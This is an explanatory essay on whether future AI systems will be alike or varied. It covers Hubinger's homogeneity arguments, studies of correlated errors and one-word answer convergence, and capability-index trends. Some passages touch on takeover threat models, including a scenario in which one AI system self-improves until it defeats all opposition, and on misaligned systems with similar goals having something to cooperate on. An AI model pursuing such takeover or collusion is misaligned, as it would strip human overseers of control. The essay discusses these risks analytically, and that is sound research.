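# Homogeneous and heterogeneous AI futures: single winners and single points of failure

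## What makes an AI future homogeneous or heterogeneous?

An AI future is homogeneous to the degree that the AI systems in use resemble one another, and heterogeneous to the degree that they differ. It would be homogeneous if every company and government ran copies of one model, and heterogeneous if each built its own kind of system by its own methods. AI safety researchers care about the difference because it affects whether a flaw in one system is also present in others, and whether a safeguard that works on one also works on others.

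The question usually comes up in discussions of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more powerful. *Takeoff*, a section of the AI Safety Atlas (a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety), compares possible takeoffs on four scales. Speed is how fast capabilities improve, and continuity is whether they improve smoothly or in jumps. Homogeneity is how alike the systems are. Polarity is how concentrated power is. A takeoff is unipolar if one AI system or organisation gains a decisive lead, and multipolar if several keep pace.

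CeSIA closes its treatment of homogeneity with two sentences on why it matters. They contain four separate claims:

1. Similar systems make AI progress more predictable.
2. Similar systems make the field more prone to winner-take-all dynamics, in which a small advantage brings nearly the whole prize.
3. Varied systems hold up better against single points of failure, meaning components whose failure brings down everything that depends on them.
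4. Varied systems are harder to monitor and control.

CeSIA qualifies all four claims with "might". It supports the claim about robustness with an analogy to farming, where a single crop is easier to manage but more exposed to a shared weakness. On control, it points out that safety measures would have to work across different systems, and that lessons from one might not carry over to another. It gives no separate argument for the claims about prediction and winners.

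Any of the four claims could be true while the others are false, although on a quick reading they sound like one trade-off, with order and danger on one side and resilience and mess on the other. The claim about prediction ties homogeneity to continuity, which CeSIA describes as a measure of surprise, so it needs a reason why similarity between systems at one moment should make progress smoother over time. The claim about winners ties homogeneity to polarity, and needs a different reason. A more basic difficulty is that "similar" might mean something different in each claim.

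### Similar in what?

In a 2020 post, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed comparing AI takeoffs by how homogeneous they are. According to MIRI's newsletter, he argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, roughly AI with human breadth, are likely to be very similar to each other. His main reason was that copying a trained system costs far less than training a rival.

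Hubinger defines the two extremes: a takeoff is very homogeneous if it involves one AI or many copies of the same AI, and heterogeneous if it involves many AIs that came out of very different training regimes. *Homogeneity*, a short online entry based on this definition, summarizes it as whether transformative AI systems will "be trained/created all in the same way". Hubinger then added that he cared most about similarity in alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the goals its makers intend. He wanted to know whether deployed systems would all be about equally aligned, or whether some would be aligned and others not.

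Systems trained in similar ways may still differ in alignment, as the first commenter on Hubinger's post argued. On the commenter's reading, Hubinger's economic reasons showed at most that systems would share their learning algorithms, but Hubinger then moved, without saying so, from shared algorithms to shared alignment, and argued that shared alignment would persist once it existed. The commenter rejected the middle step because developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower body of material) differently for different jobs, and alignment may depend a good deal on how they do it. The commenter expected systems to have similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and advised against calling a takeoff "homogeneous" without naming the respect in which it is homogeneous.

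Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Suppose a general model can already draft contracts and write software, and one firm fine-tunes it for law while another fine-tunes it for programming. On his view, the extra training only locates a task within what the model can already do. It doesn't change the goals the model acquired when it became general, so the legal and programming versions are either both aligned or both misaligned. On the commenter's view, fine-tuning may produce much of the alignment, so one version could be aligned and the other misaligned.

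This disagreement is about how much late training changes what a system is trying to do, and experiments could in principle settle it. The commenter asked whether Hubinger's picture applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and if not, what would have to change. Hubinger answered that he had in mind something like a relatively coherent "mesa-optimizer" (a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective). He added that he felt pretty uncertain.

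The commenter also expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would put in the effort to align them, whatever their design. If that is right, systems could be similarly aligned even if their underlying designs were very different.

Another commenter in the same discussion expected AI systems to share learning algorithms but to be different trained models. This commenter thought that however expensive it is to train a system from scratch, somebody will do it again after seeing it work, and that fine-tuning can turn a copy into more or less a different model.

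### The layers at which systems can be alike

The learning algorithm is the most general layer. It covers the architecture, which is the layout of a network's calculations, and the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training. CeSIA notes that many current language models share the transformer architecture. This similarity is limited, because two developers can use the same algorithm on different data and get models that differ in knowledge and behavior.

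AI systems can also share a base model, a large model that a developer trains from scratch and that others are derived from by further training. Systems that share a base model also share most of their weights, the numerical parameters set by training, and probably many of their quirks. CeSIA suggests that in a homogeneous takeoff most AI systems might be fine-tuned versions of a few base models, since only a few organisations may be able to afford the computing power to train a new one. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so developers can build on the same base without any contract between them.

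Training data is a separate layer with at least two parts: the broad material used to train the base model and the narrower material used for fine-tuning. Systems can match on one and differ on the other, as the commenter on Hubinger's post expected. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, complicates this further. The two models need not share any weights or even an architecture, so someone who measured the field's variety by counting base models would miss the connection between them.

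Homogeneity in alignment can mean that AI systems are aligned to the same degree or that they have the same goals. Two systems can be equally misaligned and have quite different goals. Hubinger thought that failures of training would tend to produce similar wrong goals, because the same training process favors the same simple proxies for what its designers wanted. Others expected the wrong goals to be closer to random. Misaligned systems with similar goals would have something to cooperate on, but they may not if their goals are closer to random.

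Users encounter homogeneity through correlated errors, which occur when models make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two models each get 20% of a set of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). If both are instead wrong on 15%, the second model is wrong on three-quarters of the questions the first gets wrong, and a second opinion is much less useful than it appears. Some of that overlap may arise because certain questions are hard for every model, so correlated errors alone do not prove a common origin.

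Errors also matter in algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or nearly the same algorithm. An applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses that software, they will all reject the applicant.

Chips and cloud services make up the bottom layer, where systems can share a dependency without being similar. Two models with nothing in common in design, data or goals may still run in the same data centre, and a power cut there stops both. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail together because of a shared flaw, such as a bad base model, or a shared dependency, such as a data centre that loses power. These problems need different remedies, since training a second, unrelated model would not stop a power cut from disabling both.

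At every layer, similarity is a matter of degree and depends on the period considered. Nobody has fixed how much systems must differ for a field to count as heterogeneous. For example, it is not obvious whether two models count as alike if both are truthful but they differ in everything else. The systems of one year may also closely resemble each other but differ from those of the year before. Hubinger expected alignment to carry over from one generation to the next, but the first commenter pointed out that alignment should change between generations if people notice faults and correct them.

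The four claims may concern similarity at different layers. A forecaster who wants to predict progress would presumably look at shared algorithms, while the protection that variety offers depends on errors and infrastructure. An inspector might not mind different base models if they came with the same kind of logs and the same tests. A field could therefore score high on the kind of similarity relevant to one claim and low on the kind relevant to another.

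### Similarity and concentration

People easily slide from "the systems are all alike" to "one player is in charge". These are separate facts. Hubinger said outright that a homogeneous takeoff need not be fast, discontinuous or unipolar, and crossing similarity with polarity gives four kinds of future:

| | Systems largely alike in design and alignment | Systems that differ in design and alignment |
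|---|---|---|
| **Unipolar** | One organisation leads decisively and runs many copies of a single model | One organisation leads decisively and runs many different kinds of AI system |
| **Multipolar** | Many organisations of comparable strength use systems with basically the same structure and alignment | Rival national projects, closed off from each other, build AI by different methods |

The most familiar of these from older writing is the unipolar, homogeneous one. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most consequential decisions. One is the "brain-in-a-box", where a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's. The paper uses three variables to tell the stories apart, one of which is polarity. It lists homogeneity separately, as a question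 that comes up only in stories with several AI systems.

Hubinger found the multipolar, homogeneous future quite plausible. In it, development is slow and continuous, and many human organisations use AI systems with essentially the same structure and alignment. These organisations remain separate actors. Even identical systems can have opposed interests if their goals are to benefit different sides, as when two copies of one model negotiate for the buyer and the seller of the same house. CeSIA describes a similar case in which many actors have similar capabilities through open source models or AI services.

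The heterogeneous, unipolar future puzzled the first commenter, who assumed that the distinction between alike and unlike only mattered when there were several powers. Hubinger answered that one human organisation might produce many different AI systems. The confusion comes from whether the poles are AI systems or organisations. A world dominated by a single AI system has little left to vary, but a single dominant laboratory can own many different systems. CeSIA's definition allows both readings, since it covers one AI system or one organisation. Counting organisations is more useful here because it leaves room for a monopolist with varied systems, who has concentrated power without putting the same flaw in every system.

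CeSIA imagines a multipolar, heterogeneous future in which AI is a closely guarded national asset. Each country or company develops AI in isolation, and the resulting systems vary widely in behaviour and safety.

The phrase "single point of failure" can apply to both polarity and homogeneity. CeSIA uses it when discussing polarity, to describe a unipolar world where much depends on the conduct and alignment of one system or organisation. In its discussion of homogeneity, the worry is that a fundamental flaw in a common architecture or training approach could affect all systems at once. Breaking up a monopolist into ten equal firms that keep the same base model would end the dependence on one organisation, but a flaw in that model could still affect all ten.

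### What a winner would win

"Winner-take-all" is similarly vague, because it doesn't specify what the winner takes. A winner might take the market, meaning most of the customers and revenue. It might take the capability lead, with systems well ahead of anyone else's. Or it might gain power over its rivals. The strongest form of that power is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all of its rivals if it chooses.

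A company can win any one of these prizes without the others. A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself may lead in capability but have hardly any customers. Hubinger expected most organisations to buy or license the first advanced AI rather than train a competitor. The licensor would then do extremely well in the market, but its customers would have much the same capabilities as the licensor while the licence lasts, unless it is holding back something better.

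Winning one prize can also help a system win the next. A scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, which Clarke and Martin include in their comparison, begins with many AI systems spread across the economy and no sudden jump in ability. One system buys more computing hardware and invests more in improving itself. The improvement speeds up its research, it pulls further ahead of the competition, and eventually it can defeat all opposition. In this scenario money leads to capability and capability leads to power, but either step can fail. Rivals may copy the improvements as they appear, or even a much better system may not let the leader overrule a state with an army. CeSIA does not specify which prize it means in its remark about winner-take-all dynamics, and showing that similar systems concentrate sales would not by itself show that they concentrate anything else.

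## How alike are today's AI systems, and why?

More than twenty companies and laboratories now offer large language models, and many trained their own from scratch. Even so, the models often give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this similarity comes from the models and how much from the questions.

Hubinger gave five reasons for expecting the first AGI systems to be very similar. Those systems do not exist yet, so today's models can't confirm or refute his prediction, but they can show whether its assumptions look right so far.

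### Hubinger's five reasons

Hubinger's main reason for expecting AI systems to be alike was that copying a model is cheap, so a developer that wants specialised products will fine-tune the model it already has. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does this, and its v3-0324 and v3.2 models both descend from one base model, V3. But sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that the finished systems will match. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", and the two DeepSeek models had different favourite answers in 40 of 96 categories.

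Hubinger's next reason is that most organisations would buy or license the first advanced system because training a rival would cost too much. This hasn't happened at the top of the field, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies all train their own models. Smaller organisations may well prefer to buy, and buying is easy, since Parikh reached all 105 models through one reseller, OpenRouter. But buyers end up with the same system only if they choose the same developer, and they now have plenty of choice. Hubinger could still prove right if training costs rise until only one or two developers can afford them.

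Some organisations would compete anyway, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expected them to copy whatever had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. This reason has held up better. CeSIA notes that most language models share the transformer architecture. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes a standard sequence of training steps that developers apply to a base model.

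Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a form of copying called distillation that Hubinger didn't list. This may make competing cheaper than he assumed, which would mean more developers but more closely related models. Distillation can also pass the older model's weaknesses on to the newer one. It is hard to know from outside how much distillation happens between companies. In a documented case within one company, DeepSeek trained v3-0324 partly on the outputs of a sibling model built for reasoning.

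The fourth reason is that AI will help to build its successors. Distillation is a simple version of this. Hubinger argued that if the first advanced system is good at alignment research, the next one should turn out about as well aligned. If developers don't use it for that, they will probably still use the methods that produced it. But the studies of current models measure things like word choice, while Hubinger's claim was about goals. Even word choice doesn't always carry over from one model to the next. In Parikh's data, Anthropic's Claude models gave increasingly conventional answers over several releases, and then some of the newer ones gave less conventional answers again.

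Finally, Hubinger expected reckless developers to arrive late. By the time smaller organisations could build an equivalent of the first advanced AI, the leaders would be so far ahead that the careless systems would be too weak by comparison to pose an existential threat. Most of the models with the strangest answers in Parikh's panel are indeed small, lightly trained or tuned by online communities to play characters. But the third strangest was DeepSeek v3.2, which comes from a major laboratory, and an unusual preference in cheese doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Whether this reason holds depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the leaders.

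### The same wrong answers

Two models that both answer a question correctly will agree even if they have nothing else in common. Shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity, because a question usually has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

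Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. On 20 of them, both models are wrong, and on 12 of those 20 they choose the same wrong option, so their agreement rate is 12/20, or 60%. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match about a third of the time, or on roughly seven of the 20. The rate leaves out the other 80 questions, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail together, and a pair that almost never does could still score 100%.

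Kim and colleagues applied this measure to two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random figure is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace exceeded the random figure, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM, so the excess isn't due to a few closely related models.

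They then used a regression to find out which pairs agree most. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On HELM, where many makers don't disclose the architecture, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an agreement rate about 13 points higher, even if the models come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025).

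The models people most want to use are the ones whose errors overlap most, which seems bad for keeping the field varied. But the overlap could have a more innocent explanation. Better models have already stopped making the easy mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong answer. Some shared errors may not be errors at all, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both choose the right one are counted as sharing an error.

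On the HELM benchmark, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of all questions. A match that close suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained almost no extra protection against errors.

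In a third dataset, which was closer to a real job, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. There were 1,800 pairings in all, and the researchers rated 450 of them by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and checked whether the models erred in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the human was too harsh on a candidate, both models will seem too generous.

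The researchers also simulated a hiring market in which each employer ranked the applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers and a randomly chosen model for each, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If employers had picked interviewees at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the 20th power). But random picking is an odd standard, because some applicants really are a poor fit, and 20 good judges with nothing in common would all reject them. The figures for multiple-choice questions have the same problem.

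### Similar models or hard questions?

If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, most people who get it wrong will say Sydney. Suppose two unrelated models each choose Sydney in 80% of their errors, and Melbourne and Perth in 10% each. When both are wrong, they will give the same answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), double the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random, even though neither has influenced the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure, which treats all wrong answers as equally likely and all questions as equally hard.

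Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the same two leaderboards to see what difference this makes. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a null model, a description of how much they would agree if they were independent. The null model in Kim's study assumes that models pick at random among wrong answers. Jo and colleagues took theirs from item response theory, a method psychologists use to analyse exams.

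Jo and colleagues' null model gives each AI model an ability θ. It gives each item a number d for how easy it is and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. An item here is a single answer option, so "Sydney" gets its own numbers and can count as a tempting mistake. The predicted chance of success is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They subtract this prediction from what each AI model did. If the resulting differences are positively correlated between two models, the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

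The models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies, when the analysis left out question difficulty. Including difficulty shrank the correlations a great deal and made some slightly negative. On this reading, much of the apparent likeness between models comes from some questions being harder than others.

Their other experiment undermines that reading. They fitted the same null model to only the OpenAI models from HELM, which presumably have a lot in common. The OpenAI models appeared almost unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models began to show.

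This happens because the null model has to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers. For example, suppose three near-copies of one model all get questions 1 to 7 right and questions 8 to 10 wrong. If they are the only models in the pool, the last three questions will look impossibly hard, so the shared failures will be no surprise. If the pool also includes a different model that gets questions 8 to 10 right and questions 1 to 3 wrong, the last three questions will no longer look impossible, and the near-copies' shared failures will need another explanation.

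The same thing happened when Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models themselves and knew which were related. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and 40 of them were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Tested without the other models, the forests looked unrelated. A test can therefore fail to detect similarity in a pool of very similar models because the pool contains nothing different. The paper also proves that a null model with enough adjustable factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

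Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the HELM models are truly independent or too alike for the test to work. The HuggingFace results are clearer. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the HuggingFace models formed two clusters. These corresponded to developer and model family, not to overall accuracy or subjects such as mathematics. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

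Both papers can be right. Kim's figures measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Someone who wants a second opinion needs to know that whatever the cause. If both models say Sydney, it makes no difference to the user whether they share a flaw or the question misled each of them separately. The cause matters to someone deciding whether to pay for more variety. A model from outside a family should not share a flaw peculiar to that family, but a question that misleads every system will mislead the added model too.

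A question may be hard for every current model because all of them learned from the same misleading web pages. Under the null model, their shared errors would count as an effect of difficulty, although they are the kind of similarity that people worry about. Better statistics on the same models won't separate the effects of shared training material from those of inherent difficulty. For that, researchers would need a system that had learned from different material, or people's answers to the same questions.

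### Requests with no right answer

Agreement between models is more surprising on open-ended requests than on multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for models to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and put each one to more than 70 models, collecting 50 answers per model.

They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. A single model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe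 a phone case.

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless you know how similar two independent answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That is a very low point of comparison, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a good deal of vocabulary. They now acknowledge this by calling it a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

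For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. The low end of the range that Jiang's team found between models is therefore about what two different ideas would score.

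Some excess similarity remained. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, while the ordinary pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. The true excess could be larger, because the different-idea pairs also came from AI models. A writing style common to all the models would raise those pairs' scores and hide part of the excess, much as a pool of similar models did in the work on multiple-choice questions.

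The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared it to a river and only 3% to weaving. The two-group description was wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more alike than it implied.

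However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps they would choose that metaphor as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but gave up on the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Parikh's census avoids the problems posed by embeddings and by the lack of human answers. Each model gave eight one-word answers in each of 96 categories, so a program could check for exact matches. Oaks made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammers 95% of the tools, and roses 92% of the flowers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of the total.

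For 20 of the categories, psychologists had earlier recorded what people say first when asked for examples. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their responses, compared with 36% for people's most common answer. Only 31% of people said oak. Each model answered eight times, but this repetition doesn't fully explain the gap. When Parikh gave each model a single vote, the most common answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's in the 14 categories with full human data.

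The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates, around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word. The people were more predictable than the models when naming a country. Two-thirds of them named the United States, which the models did twice in 820 answers. Still, this is the best available evidence that models vary less than people do, though the task is trivial.

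Models that avoid the obvious answer also tend to choose the same alternative. When models were asked to name a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. Answers from the 87 models made by major laboratories were slightly more concentrated than those from the panel as a whole. It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen grew more conventional with successive releases, but Parikh found no reliable trend across the six main product lines when comparing models of similar size.

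### Where the similarity comes from

Models could resemble each other because they learned from the same broad material, or because their developers then trained them further in the same way. This further training usually has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on examples of instructions and good answers. Preference training then teaches it which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

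The makers of some open models publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so Parikh could test when the similarity appears. The census scores an answer by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of other models' answers that match it. Each extra bit means the answer is half as common. Answers from one of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, averaged 5.88 bits as a base model and 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning. The other two stages lowered the average only to 2.15.

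Part of the drop comes from how base models respond, not from fine-tuning. They continue text and often don't answer the question at all, so their answers look unusual. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities inside the base models. Given about six popular answers per category, the base models already ranked the most popular answer across the whole field first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share.

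Fortier and colleagues tested the same idea by experiment. They fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they later tested. The fine-tuned model still used some images much more often than others, so it must have acquired this tendency before fine-tuning. Next they added one metaphor on each test topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common in the model's answers, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of them. Adding a strange image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

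From this they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because in their own data the model did learn to prefer the sandwich after seeing it five to seven times. A more careful conclusion would be that fine-tuning can easily strengthen an existing preference but needs repetition to add a new one.

Fortier and colleagues also brought out base models' preferences without any fine-tuning, by opening the text with "Sure! Happy to help." With that opening, Meta's model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. Since three organisations trained these models separately, overlapping training text is the obvious explanation. But the experiment covered five topics and small models, and the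 researchers didn't examine the training text.

If training text is the cause, word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' favorite answers. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet the models in the census named potato in only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. Parikh calculated that if models picked words in proportion to how often people use them, the average favorite would get 12% of the answers, but it got 63%.

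*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) provides a little more evidence that shared training text makes models alike. Fukui asked models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. The models tended to go wrong on the same features, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions. The evidence is limited because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, and because the study doesn't separate the effect of shared text from that of confusing questions.

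Later choices can make models less alike again. The two DeepSeek models with a common base differ, for example, although part of the difference is that v3.2 chooses more randomly among its options. Prompt wording can also make answers less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

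These results bear on the argument between Hubinger and his first commenter about how much late training can change. For metaphors and one-word answers, late training mostly changes which of its existing options a model produces, which is closer to Hubinger's view. None of these experiments tested whether goals work the same way.

### Similarity layer by layer

How alike today's systems are depends on the layer, and the evidence is much better for some layers than for others.

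| Layer | How alike? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Very alike in outline | Most language models use transformers, and developers follow similar training steps |
| Base model | Mixed: the leading companies train their own, but many finished models share a base | The range of developers in Parikh's panel; the two DeepSeek models built on V3 |
| Broad training data | Probably much overlap | Indirect: Fortier and colleagues found shared preferences in three separately trained base models |
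| Later training | Similar steps, sometimes with very different results | The DeepSeek models' different favorites in 40 of 96 categories |
| Distillation | Unknown between companies | One documented case within DeepSeek |
| Errors | Considerable overlap, with a disputed cause | Kim and colleagues on shared wrong answers; Jo and colleagues on question difficulty |
| One-word answers | More alike than people's | Parikh's comparison in 20 categories |
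| Longer open-ended answers | Somewhat alike, by less than the first figures suggested | Jiang and colleagues, with the stricter comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Alignment | Unknown | None of these studies measured goals |
| Chips and cloud services | Not something that answers can reveal | None of these studies examined them |

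## Does similarity make AI progress easier to predict?

CeSIA gives no argument for its claim that similar AI systems would make progress more predictable, but one is easy to supply. Most developers now build transformers and train them in much the same way. If they all use the same methods, a forecaster who measures how one company's models improve also learns something about how other companies' models improve.

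The usual tool for this is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. In the simplest version, error falls as a power of the computation used:

L = A · C^(−b)

L is the error, which for a language model usually means how badly it predicts the next word. C is the amount of computation, and A and b are constants. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining error by about 11%. A developer can train a few small models, work out A and b, and estimate how good a far more expensive model will be before paying for it. But the constants are specific to a training recipe, so a developer who changes the recipe may have to measure them again.

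In their 2024 work on "observational scaling laws", Yangjun Ruan and colleagues asked whether one law could cover models from many developers, using published test results for existing models instead of training new ones. A few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in scores, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into those abilities. A forecaster could therefore use the same curve shape for a new family, but would still have to find out how efficient that family was.

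### One score for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and gives each model a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it because benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) tend to stop being useful within one to three years. Once the best models all score near 100%, a test can't distinguish between them. The ECI avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

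The method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability rather than computation, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Jo and colleagues applied a closely related method to individual questions.

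Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 142 would score about 35%, and one at 150 would score 73%. But a model at 160 would score 95%, and another 8 points would raise that only to 99%, so the forecaster would need a harder test. In the real data, the medium-effort version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

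The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. According to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between two models is meaningful. Each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Whether progress looks like a straight line therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

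A single score also works best when models are good and bad at the same things. Jo and colleagues found clusters among the HuggingFace models, which suggests that a single score already loses some information. It would lose much more if someone built a system that was superhuman at physics but very bad at conversation.

### A straight line with a bend in it

For most of the past two years, the ECI record has been easy to forecast. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, and all 13 models, which come from three companies, are within 2.2 points of it.

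The 13 are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The record for other models had risen by only 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data from December 2021 to December 2025, pooled all types of model and fitted two joined lines to the records, placing the join where the fit was best. The fitted lines rose by 8.3 points a year up to 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

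The evidence for a bend is good but not overwhelming. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamplings of the record-setters, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The speed-up is plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch didn't test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well. If it would, there might be no particular moment when progress sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separately measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch also found an acceleration in that measure, of 40% in October 2024.

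OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break and a few weeks after the end of its 90% range. The estimated break is probably early because Epoch required the two lines to meet. The first reasoning models scored well above the old trend, so a fitted line with no jump has to steepen before their release to reach their scores. When reasoning and other models are given separate lines, extending the reasoning line backwards makes the two cross in about February 2024. Something else may also have sped up progress that spring.

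DeepSeek's models show the effect of the new recipe more closely. V3, released in December 2024, has an ECI of 133.1. R1, a reasoning model built on the same base and released less than a month later, has an ECI of 139.7. On the estimates Epoch uses, R1 took only about 18% more computation in total than V3. The 6.6-point gain is about as much as the old trend produced in a year, and no scaling law fitted to the old recipe would have predicted it.

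The other leading companies soon did the same. The table compares five models with the old trend, which is the line that Epoch fitted to models without reasoning. The line is extended by a few weeks for the last two models.

| Developer and model | Released | ECI | Old trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.9 | +4.8 |
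| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 135.5 | +6.3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 136.1 | +8.5 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 136.2 | −3.2 |

Epoch drew the old trend with hindsight, but a forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have done little better. The record had risen by less than 4 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who expected that rate to continue would have been wrong about four companies within about six months, in the same direction each time.

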